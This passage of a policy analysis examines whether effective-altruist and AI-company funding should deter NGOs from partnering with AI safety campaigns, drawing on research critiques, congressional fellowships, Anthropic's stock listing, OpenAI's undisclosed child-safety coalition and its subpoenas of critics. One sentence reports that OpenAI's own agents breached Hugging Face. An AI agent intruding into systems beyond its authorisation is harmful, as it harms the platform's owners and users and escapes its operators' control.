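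*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. If so, even a strict longtermist would have a reason to fund some of AlgorithmWatch's work.

### Rights and the appearance of neutrality

Loi and colleagues argue that a campaign against human extinction is not politically or ethically neutral, though it can appear so because almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad. A calculation that adds up lives can easily include trillions of people who do not exist yet, but it has no obvious way to include dignity or justice, so it favours the moral views that are easiest to compute. Loi and colleagues prefer theories that treat rights as limits nobody may cross, however much good crossing them would do elsewhere.

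This is a good reason for a human rights organisation to reject longtermist mathematics, but a weaker reason to reject campaigns against extinction risk. A company that exposes everyone on Earth to a 1% risk of death without their consent seems to violate their rights, whether or not any future generations exist. Mary Robinson, the former UN human rights chief, signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, and doing so did not require a theory about trillions of people.

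Loi and colleagues' most discouraging claim for a would-be partner is that genuine dialogue remains impossible while longtermist methods dominate. Three of their four reasons concern method, specifically expected value, rights and the treatment of uncertainty. The other is that those who control the "long-term" narrative also command large resources. An AI safety group could answer the objections about method by arguing only from risks to people alive today, without giving up any of its donors. Coefficient Giving also funds global health on a scale similar to AI safety, which suggests that longtermism overrides other concerns less completely than Loi and colleagues fear.

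### Gebru and Torres on the movement's ideology

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the ideas more completely. They published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and DAIR presents it to a wider public in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that share ideas about the importance of AGI.

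Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

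An organisation that accepted this account could hardly join an EA-backed campaign, because it would regard the campaign's founding ideas as discriminatory. The critique has reached people who work on human rights. Jaiswal (2025), a human rights consultant, summarised it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That shows some interest in the argument, but not how many human rights organisations agree with it.

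Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collect replies to this accusation. Some AI safety researchers call it unfair. Other people, including some outside the field, say that it conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Bristow and colleagues add that the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs, and suggest separating the general idea of AI safety from any particular version of it, so that people can criticise a version without rejecting the general idea.

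Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, and to stop trying to build one that can do everything. Many AI safety campaigners could accept that recommendation, and the ban on superintelligence that FLI is campaigning for would cover much of what Gebru and Torres oppose. But a shared demand may not be enough for a partnership if one side thinks the other's philosophy descends from eugenics.

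Torres has since also criticized the movement's spending, complaining, for example, that Effective Ventures paid $18.5 million for a mansion in Oxfordshire. Such spending could put off a partner who has no opinion about longtermism.

### Funded staff in Washington

Grants can also spread a donor's priorities by paying for staff. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon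 fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

American law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows, and other organisations also fund them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

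Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term effects. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon may well have had no test of belief and still attracted mostly people who shared the donor's concerns. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

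Loi and colleagues use one of these placements as their main example of influence. The fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". The placement shows that an EA donor paid for someone with access to an important senator, but to show influence they would need evidence that Heinrich took a position because of the fellow. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator decided policy himself and that the office's Horizon fellow always worked under senior staff.

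Loi and colleagues also name FLI and Open Philanthropy together as influential organisations in AI policy, just before describing the spread of effective altruist ideas, staff and money. Most of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, but a reader could easily conclude from this passage that FLI depends on EA grants.

They also argue that longtermists worry about risks that don't threaten companies' profits, because the companies do well if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. This is a fair criticism of safety research that lets a company look responsible while it avoids blame for present harms. But it doesn't apply to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the companies from building the product they are racing to sell.

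Only about a seventh of AlgorithmWatch's main text is about money and influence, and most of the argument does not depend on who the donors are. Loi and colleagues do not say that AlgorithmWatch has refused or would refuse a grant or an invitation because of its source.

Politico also reported that Public Citizen, the ACLU and others held a briefing in Congress in September 2023 on the threat that existing AI systems pose to civil rights. It presented the briefing as part of an effort to build a counterweight to the EA network. Public Citizen's wish for a counterweight did not stop it from cooperating later. By 2026 it had signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, and an ACLU employee had attended the meeting that settled the text.

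### Whether extinction risk crowds out present harms

The objection to a longtermist agenda matters more if attention to extinction risk reduces attention to discrimination. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would take up AI once and then lose interest. A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that has received large Open Philanthropy grants, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others.

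*The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, makes a similar complaint but blames companies investing in very large models. It argues that their promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. An NGO could accept this argument and still join an AI safety group in opposing those companies.

Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. A critic has to show that (1) some effect has occurred, such as more hype and investment in AI, (2) talk of existential risk caused it, and (3) it draws attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues question each step. For example, ChatGPT's release could explain the increase in both investment and worry about extinction. But they accept that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation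 could distract from current harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

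Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in every group rated these harms as more likely than existential risks. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

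These results are good evidence against the idea that a scary headline makes ordinary people forget about discrimination. But Raji and Venkatasubramanian were worried about institutions, and the results cannot show how a foundation divides its budget or what a Senate committee has time for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

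### Money as a source of division

Bristow and colleagues list "resource imbalance" among the grievances that AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms, hold against AI safety researchers. The ethics side believes that the safety side has more money, is better organised, and is more successful at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. Bristow and colleagues compiled these views from published arguments and comments on drafts, and they warn that they are describing stereotypes. They add that some people on the safety side deny that the imbalance exists.

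The size of any imbalance depends on which funding is counted. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, a figure they took from a 2023 overview on the forum LessWrong, but they give no total for AI ethics. A fair comparison would have to include university posts, government grants, company ethics teams and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Coefficient alone far outspends the Humanity AI programme, so an imbalance among private donors is likely, but its size across all funding remains uncertain.

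Even a large funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics would not prove that safety takes money away from ethics, because safety donors might not be willing to fund ethics work instead. Many EA donors choose between AI safety and causes such as malaria or animal welfare, so digital rights groups might receive little of the money if AI safety grants stopped. The two fields compete more directly for legislators' attention, since time spent in a briefing on one is not available for the other.

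Two large studies have measured how far the research communities have separated. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides, but most of this concentration reflects the general shape of the network, since randomly relabelling the authors gave almost 53%.

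In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They used a language model to score 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields, on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. About 95% did not engage in any depth. Only 32 papers directly attacked or dismissed the other field, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and improved after they read its explanations and revised some of their own judgements.

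Both pairs of researchers suspect that money contributes to the divide, but neither measured its effect. Roytburg and Miller say that separate conferences, departments and funding streams sustain the gap, but they collected no data on who funded the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding. They say that private funding, lobbying and other economic and political factors may be the main drivers of open confrontation, but leave the question to others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also says that financial interests contribute, but calls it simplistic to treat them and competition as the only causes. Researchers could start testing the idea by matching each paper to its declared funders.

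If the low rate of confrontation means that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other, an NGO that takes its advice from ethics researchers may never hear from an AI safety group, let alone reject one over its donors.

### Jacobin's charge that the movement funds itself

In a November 2026 Jacobin article, Jacob Davis argues that critics of EA are wrong to focus on its philosophy. He thinks the movement now cares less about its founding principles than about supporting a small, privileged circle around the technology industry. In his account, AI safety grants pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that mostly employ insiders.

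Davis supports this by applying EA's own test for choosing causes. He sets aside the importance of AI safety and argues that it is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and not neglected, because Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. He adds that much safety research has made AI more capable, which most effective altruists consider dangerous.

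The point about neglect is weak because Anthropic's share price reflects what investors expect to earn from building AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on preventing a catastrophe. The point about tractability is stronger, since methods for aligning AI remain imperfect after years of grants. But it applies only to technical research, and the groups most likely to approach an NGO are those that want laws or a ban.

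Davis's evidence that the money stays inside the movement is also incomplete. The large share of Coefficient's grants that goes to AI shows which cause it favours, but Davis would need to know who works at each organisation to show that the recipients are effective altruists. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Politico in 2023 that it funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Coefficient's commitments to GiveWell's recommended programmes show that it also still gives to people outside the movement. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Coefficient describing the 2026 commitment as "a one-off surge", but Coefficient has since promised more money for the following two years.

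Jacobin and AlgorithmWatch would give an NGO nearly opposite reasons for caution. Loi and colleagues fear that effective altruists apply their principles too strictly, while Davis thinks they have largely stopped applying them. An AI safety group could meet AlgorithmWatch's objection by changing its arguments. To meet Davis's, its donors would have to start funding people outside their own circle, for example through a grant to an established NGO.

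## Suspicion of AI company money and hidden sponsors

An NGO that has no objection to longtermism may still suspect that AI safety money comes from AI companies or helps them. The suspicion has some basis, because two of the biggest funders of AI safety groups, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were among the first investors in Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz

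joined it. Some AI safety groups want governments to restrict the company. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, many of its staff have become rich enough to be large donors too.

### What a donor's shares could change

A donor who owns shares in an AI company loses money if a strict law lowers their price. Suppose a foundation holds $5 billion of such shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $250 million. A ban on superintelligence that halved the share price would cut its giving by $125 million a year. Staff who believe their grants save lives would therefore have a charitable reason to prefer a milder law, and the groups they fund would have a reason not to press for the stricter one. That reason disappears once the donor sells the shares, so a cautious partner should care more about what a donor still holds than about where the fortune came from.

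Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. The example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient made the grant before Anthropic's listing, so the listing cannot have paid for it, and nothing suggests that Redwood was lenient with OpenAI. But a research group that hopes for a share of the expected money now has a financial interest in the companies' success.

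People also move between the funders and the companies. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains his decision to help design Claude's character. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong asked why he would take shares at all, and argued that someone who evaluates an AI system should not stand to lose huge sums by concluding that it is unsafe.

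Critics of effective altruism (EA) expect Anthropic's IPO to greatly strengthen the movement. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and has predicted that its shares would bring the movement billions of dollars. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes new billionaires and multimillionaires at the company who are effective altruists, openly or not, or are at least curious about the movement. Neither critic can yet know how much these people will give, or whether any of it will reach groups that campaign.

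The new donors may also disagree about what they want. In *The Flood*, an essay on how AI company staff might spend their fortunes in politics, Leicht reports an "astounding" range of views among them. They differ on whether to keep the most advanced models inside the laboratories or release them publicly in stages, and on whether to nationalise the companies or trust them as responsible stewards. An AI safety group could find a donor at an AI company who wants that company restricted, but a partner NGO would have to trust that the donor was sincere.

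### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic also spends its own money on politics. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and has affiliated campaign committees for each party. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, has raised more than $140 million from AI industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

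Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, so that group has closer links to an AI company than most AI safety campaigners. Leicht writes that a left-wing populist might be keen to talk about AI risk but "profoundly uninterested" in groups with ties to the companies. That is one analyst's forecast about politicians, and the same essay contains evidence that unions and child safety groups have been less particular about such ties.

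Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. It would write the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in exchange, override many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan over the override. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that AI safety groups had committed to an alliance with unions and child safety groups that would never accept such a trade. He warns that AI safety advocates risk acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". If he is right, the unions influenced the AI safety groups' position more than Anthropic did.

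Anthropic's own preference seems to have been different. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and it too would have overridden state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes regularly about AI safety and praises some of what Anthropic does, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law. A few months earlier, a group that shares a leader with the political organisation Anthropic chose to support had campaigned against the same kind of bargain. Anthropic's gift had not made the group its mouthpiece, though the company may still benefit when Carson's organisations back rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

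### Williams's argument and the best reply

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

These complaints call for different remedies. If the problem is closeness to AI companies, donors could sell their shares and staff could stop moving between funders and companies. Those steps wouldn't address an openness to handing the future to AI, because a donor with no shares might still believe that AI could acceptably replace humanity, a view sometimes called successionism. An NGO that defends human rights would have good reason to avoid a campaign inspired by that belief.

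The charge that the movement is too close to the AI industry holds only if the ties exist, they change what donors fund or what groups demand, and that change leaves the movement unable to stop the industry. The investments and job moves show that the ties exist. Their effect on behaviour is harder to show, and the best reply to Williams is the record of the campaigning groups. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI campaign to ban or halt the work that gives Anthropic and OpenAI much of their value. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities as a donor.

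Some of the sharpest criticism of the companies also comes from organisations with EA money. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, of which Open Philanthropy had been a major funder. In an essay for the magazine that published Williams, he accused utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Such a public split would be unlikely if the movement existed to protect the company.

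This reply is limited because opposing OpenAI proves little about donors who own shares in Anthropic, since a setback for one company can help the other. The only fair test is a demand that would also hurt Anthropic, such as a general ban on superintelligence. Coefficient's largest AI grants go to technical research, which companies can use to make their products safer and easier to sell, so Williams's charge fits the movement as a whole better than it fits the groups that ask NGOs for signatures. The charge mostly doesn't apply to FLI, because its endowment came from cryptocurrency.

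An NGO could accept Williams's argument and still campaign on AI, on the grounds that organisations outside the movement should be running such campaigns.

### The child safety coalition that OpenAI paid for

The clearest case of NGOs reacting to a funder involves OpenAI rather than EA donors. It began in October 2025, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, an established group that rates media for families, had sponsored the bill and then proposed putting similar rules to a public vote. OpenAI proposed a rival measure.

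OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their separate measures on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the resulting Parents & Kids Safe AI Act as a joint effort and said it had written the text itself. The measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop advertising aimed at children and submit to independent safety audits. Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, publicly welcomed OpenAI's "full support". OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* cites.

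OpenAI's lawyers had meanwhile set up a campaign committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The company disclosed its sponsorship to the state in its *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it signed on 22 January that includes "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. Child safety groups were told much less. The most detailed account is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026), a privacy software company's blog post that retells an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. It reports that February emails to child safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer.

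The ballot campaign stopped that month, and the coalition turned to the state legislature. In March it asked groups to endorse a set of principles for AI child safety, which the Standard described as vague but fairly uncontroversial. By then the small print mentioning OpenAI was gone, and the coalition's home page and list of members did not mention the company either.

The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Two resigned when they learned that OpenAI was behind it, and a third told the Standard that it first heard of the connection when the newspaper called. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* quotes an unnamed non-profit leader who described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining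 and declined. He said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it deals with children.

### Source, concealment or policy

The organisations involved objected to different things, and several had opposed OpenAI's plans before anyone reported on the hidden sponsorship.

| Organisation | What it did in 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Eight child safety and technology groups | Wrote to legislators against the ballot measure, February | Policy |
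| Fairplay and Encode | Jointly opposed the measure, February | Source and policy |
| EPIC and allies | Asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, March | Source and policy |
| Two coalition members | Resigned | Source or concealment |
| Fairplay | Declined to join the coalition | Source |
| Common Sense Media | Worked openly with OpenAI | None |

The February letter from Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) is almost entirely about the measure's text. The measure defined "severe harms" as serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or violence, which excluded mental distress. It appeared to block class actions over harm to children. Families could not sue under it, and the attorney general could seek at most $1,000 for each violation, or $10,000 for a wilful one. The public would never see the safety audits. The legislature would need a supermajority to change any of this, even to strengthen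 it.

John Bennett, who signed first, also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had lobbied beside it for years. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he called this his first alarm bell. An NGO that accepts a controversial partner can thus damage its relations with existing allies, even when it is completely open about the partnership.

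EPIC (2026) linked its criticism of the policy to the company behind it. In a letter, its coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and said that a company with this record "does not get to write the rules". Fairplay (2026) and Encode said more generally in a joint statement that industry could not write its own rules for protecting children.

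The two resignations are the best evidence about funding. Both groups had already endorsed the coalition's principles, which had not changed, so something about the sponsor drove them out. But they learned who the sponsor was at the same time as they learned that it had hidden its role, so their departure does not show whether they would have joined an openly sponsored coalition. Fairplay probably would not have joined one. When OpenAI published a child safety plan under its own name in April, Golin dismissed it in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) as "half-measures" meant to quiet public anger.

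Critics of OpenAI's proposals were concerned with the details and who would write them, not with the general ideas. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed* (Novak, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that, like OpenAI's proposals, requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored the bill, was among the legislators to whom Bennett and his allies had addressed their letter.

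### What the case says about EA money

Golin, who runs an established organisation, declined an invitation and gave the sponsor as his reason. There is no similar direct evidence about EA donors. His refusal shows that NGOs do sometimes turn down a partner because of who funds it, and that some will say so publicly. This makes the lack of similar statements about Good Ventures or FLI slightly stronger evidence that their money does not deter NGOs. The difference is slight because a child safety group loses nothing by criticising OpenAI, whereas an NGO that attacked a large foundation might offend a potential funder.

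Unlike an EA foundation, OpenAI was helping to write rules that it would have to obey, and this difference mattered most to its critics. Moskovitz's foundation would not have to obey an AI law, though its donor could gain or lose through his investments. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be a group that took Anthropic's money to promote a bill Anthropic had drafted. The California case suggests that many child safety and digital rights groups would refuse to join such a group.

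Some of the same organisations worked readily with AI safety groups. Bennett's initiative is a project of Common Cause in California, and Haworth leads the Tech Oversight Project. Common Cause and the Tech Oversight Project both signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration. Fairplay issued its statement with Encode, a grantee of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. OpenAI could have pointed out that Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI executive Ann O'Leary had made a similar argument when the company subpoenaed non-profit critics. According to The Decoder, she told reporters that she wanted to know whether the critics' backers held shares in competitors. O'Leary later signed the form that named OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor. Fairplay either did not know about Tallinn's investment or did not think it made Encode a front for Anthropic.

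### The charge against Humans First

AI safety groups have themselves been accused of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign as a grassroots movement while hiding who pays for it. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, which holds town hall meetings and calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement", of doing this. According to the article, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. Neither Zhang nor Agarwal appears on the Humans First website. The group recruited Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, as a co-founder, and now calls him a senior fellow.

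The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, has a political interest in the story because it opposes AI regulation, which it equates with censorship, and wants conservatives to keep away from the campaign. It prints Humans First's description of itself but not a response from the group to the charge. It also wrongly calls FLI "EA-funded" and offers no evidence that the campaign wants to censor anyone.

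The article's claims about the founders are specific, and anyone could check them against state records. If they are correct, Humans First should have told the people it recruited. But they do not establish that EA donors fund the group. The article traces more than $12 million from Coefficient to the Center for AI Safety, but no grant from either to Humans First. It also concedes that Bannon and Glenn Beck may hold their views on AI sincerely. OpenAI's coalition is a much clearer case because one company paid for all of it. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, reviewed the coalition's website and told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

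A progressive NGO might care about Humans First because, if an ally leaves its founders off its website, journalists may identify them later, and every partner will then have to explain what it knew.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Access Now left an alliance with technology companies even though the companies' role had been public from the start. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021, *Technology Ethics in Action*), and civil society organisations joined knowing about the companies' role. Access Now resigned in October 2020, writing that civil society had a shrinking role in the partnership and that membership had not led the companies to change their attitudes or to consult such groups systematically. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition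 for mass surveillance, while the partnership preferred to manage the risks.

Access Now left because it had too little influence over a body that its opponents had founded. Money was not among its reasons, and Access Now itself accepts corporate donations. The danger it faced was "ethics-washing", a term discussed by Green and colleagues, in which companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation without committing to behave better. Having a respected human rights group as a member makes that easier, whether or not the funders are disclosed.

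An AI safety group that names its donors from the start can avoid the anger that OpenAI's coalition provoked, and can correct mistaken beliefs, such as that Musk funds FLI. A register of donors is not enough. OpenAI had put its name on a state form two months before the March emails, but the groups that received them still felt misled because nobody had told them directly. The AI safety group should state in the invitation itself who funds it, how much of its budget each large donor provides, and whether any of them holds shares in an AI company.

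Such candour will put off some partners who would never have asked, and it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A union that learns of a donor's Anthropic shares still has to decide whether they have influenced the group, and it will learn more from the laws the group supports than from the group's accounts. Campaigning for a law that would wipe out much of its donor's fortune is about the best evidence a group can give that the shares haven't influenced it.

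## Political attacks on effective altruism funding

Opponents of AI regulation publicise who funds AI safety groups, and OpenAI has used a court case to demand the donors' names. Because of these tactics, an NGO that campaigns with such a group may have to reassure its members, answer reporters or pay a lawyer, even if the donors are respectable and the group has been open about them.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

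In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that rich donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He called the groups they funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) summarises the charge as a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires, with Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among the backers.

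Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. By her account, Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most. Because she counts Buterin among the EA donors, an NGO that relied on her account could mistake FLI for an EA-funded group.

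The $1 billion total is believable, given how much Coefficient alone spends on AI. Sacks's evidence for its effect is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. The two countries also differ in their governments, press and recent economic history, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grants. Much of the money also paid for technical research that the public never sees.

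Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns. Weiss-Blatt's map also includes university laboratories and blogs, and their similar language does not show that they coordinate. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential in AI and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks.

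### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had started asking about its critics' funding three months earlier. In early August 2025 it served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, partly to stop it from converting into a for-profit business. Encode had filed an amicus brief as an outside party, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

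Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine demands that OpenAI later made public. Some were about Musk, such as whether he had helped to found or fund Encode. Others went much further. OpenAI wanted:

- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates;
- any communication with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or FLI about OpenAI or the lawsuit;
- every document about OpenAI's governance and structure;
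- every document about SB 53, which Encode was then sponsoring.

Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Encode objected to the demand for its private communications and did not hand them over.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena a "routine step". He argued that Encode had involved itself in an ongoing case without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

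Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then campaigned against its restructuring, accepted part of this defence. He agreed that because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, it had a right to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these requests were neither. Non-profits often file amicus briefs and very rarely receive subpoenas for doing so, and Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. Three other subpoena recipients Page knew of had filed no brief in the case.

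By October 2025, at least seven non-profits had disclosed subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included Encode, FLI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), as well as Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation. The Decoder reports that The Midas Project, a small AI watchdog, received a subpoena nearly identical to Encode's. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* also lists CANI, another critic of the restructuring, among the groups that faced subpoenas or complaints.

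OpenAI therefore did not choose whom to subpoena based on EA funding. Its demands named Musk, Meta and FLI, and neither Ekō nor the San Francisco Foundation is an AI safety group, though only a full list of both organisations' donors could rule out an EA grant. Encode, the Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had all publicly criticised OpenAI's restructuring, and Page says all four had criticised Musk too. An established NGO that avoided every EA donor could still have received a subpoena if it had joined their campaign against the restructuring.

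### What an innocent recipient pays

A subpoena burdens even a recipient with nothing to hide. Page noted that lawyers are expensive and called the result "an effective tax on criticism". Encode, which had three full-time employees, had to respond while the legislature was still debating SB 53. Calvin described the episode as the most stressful of his professional life.

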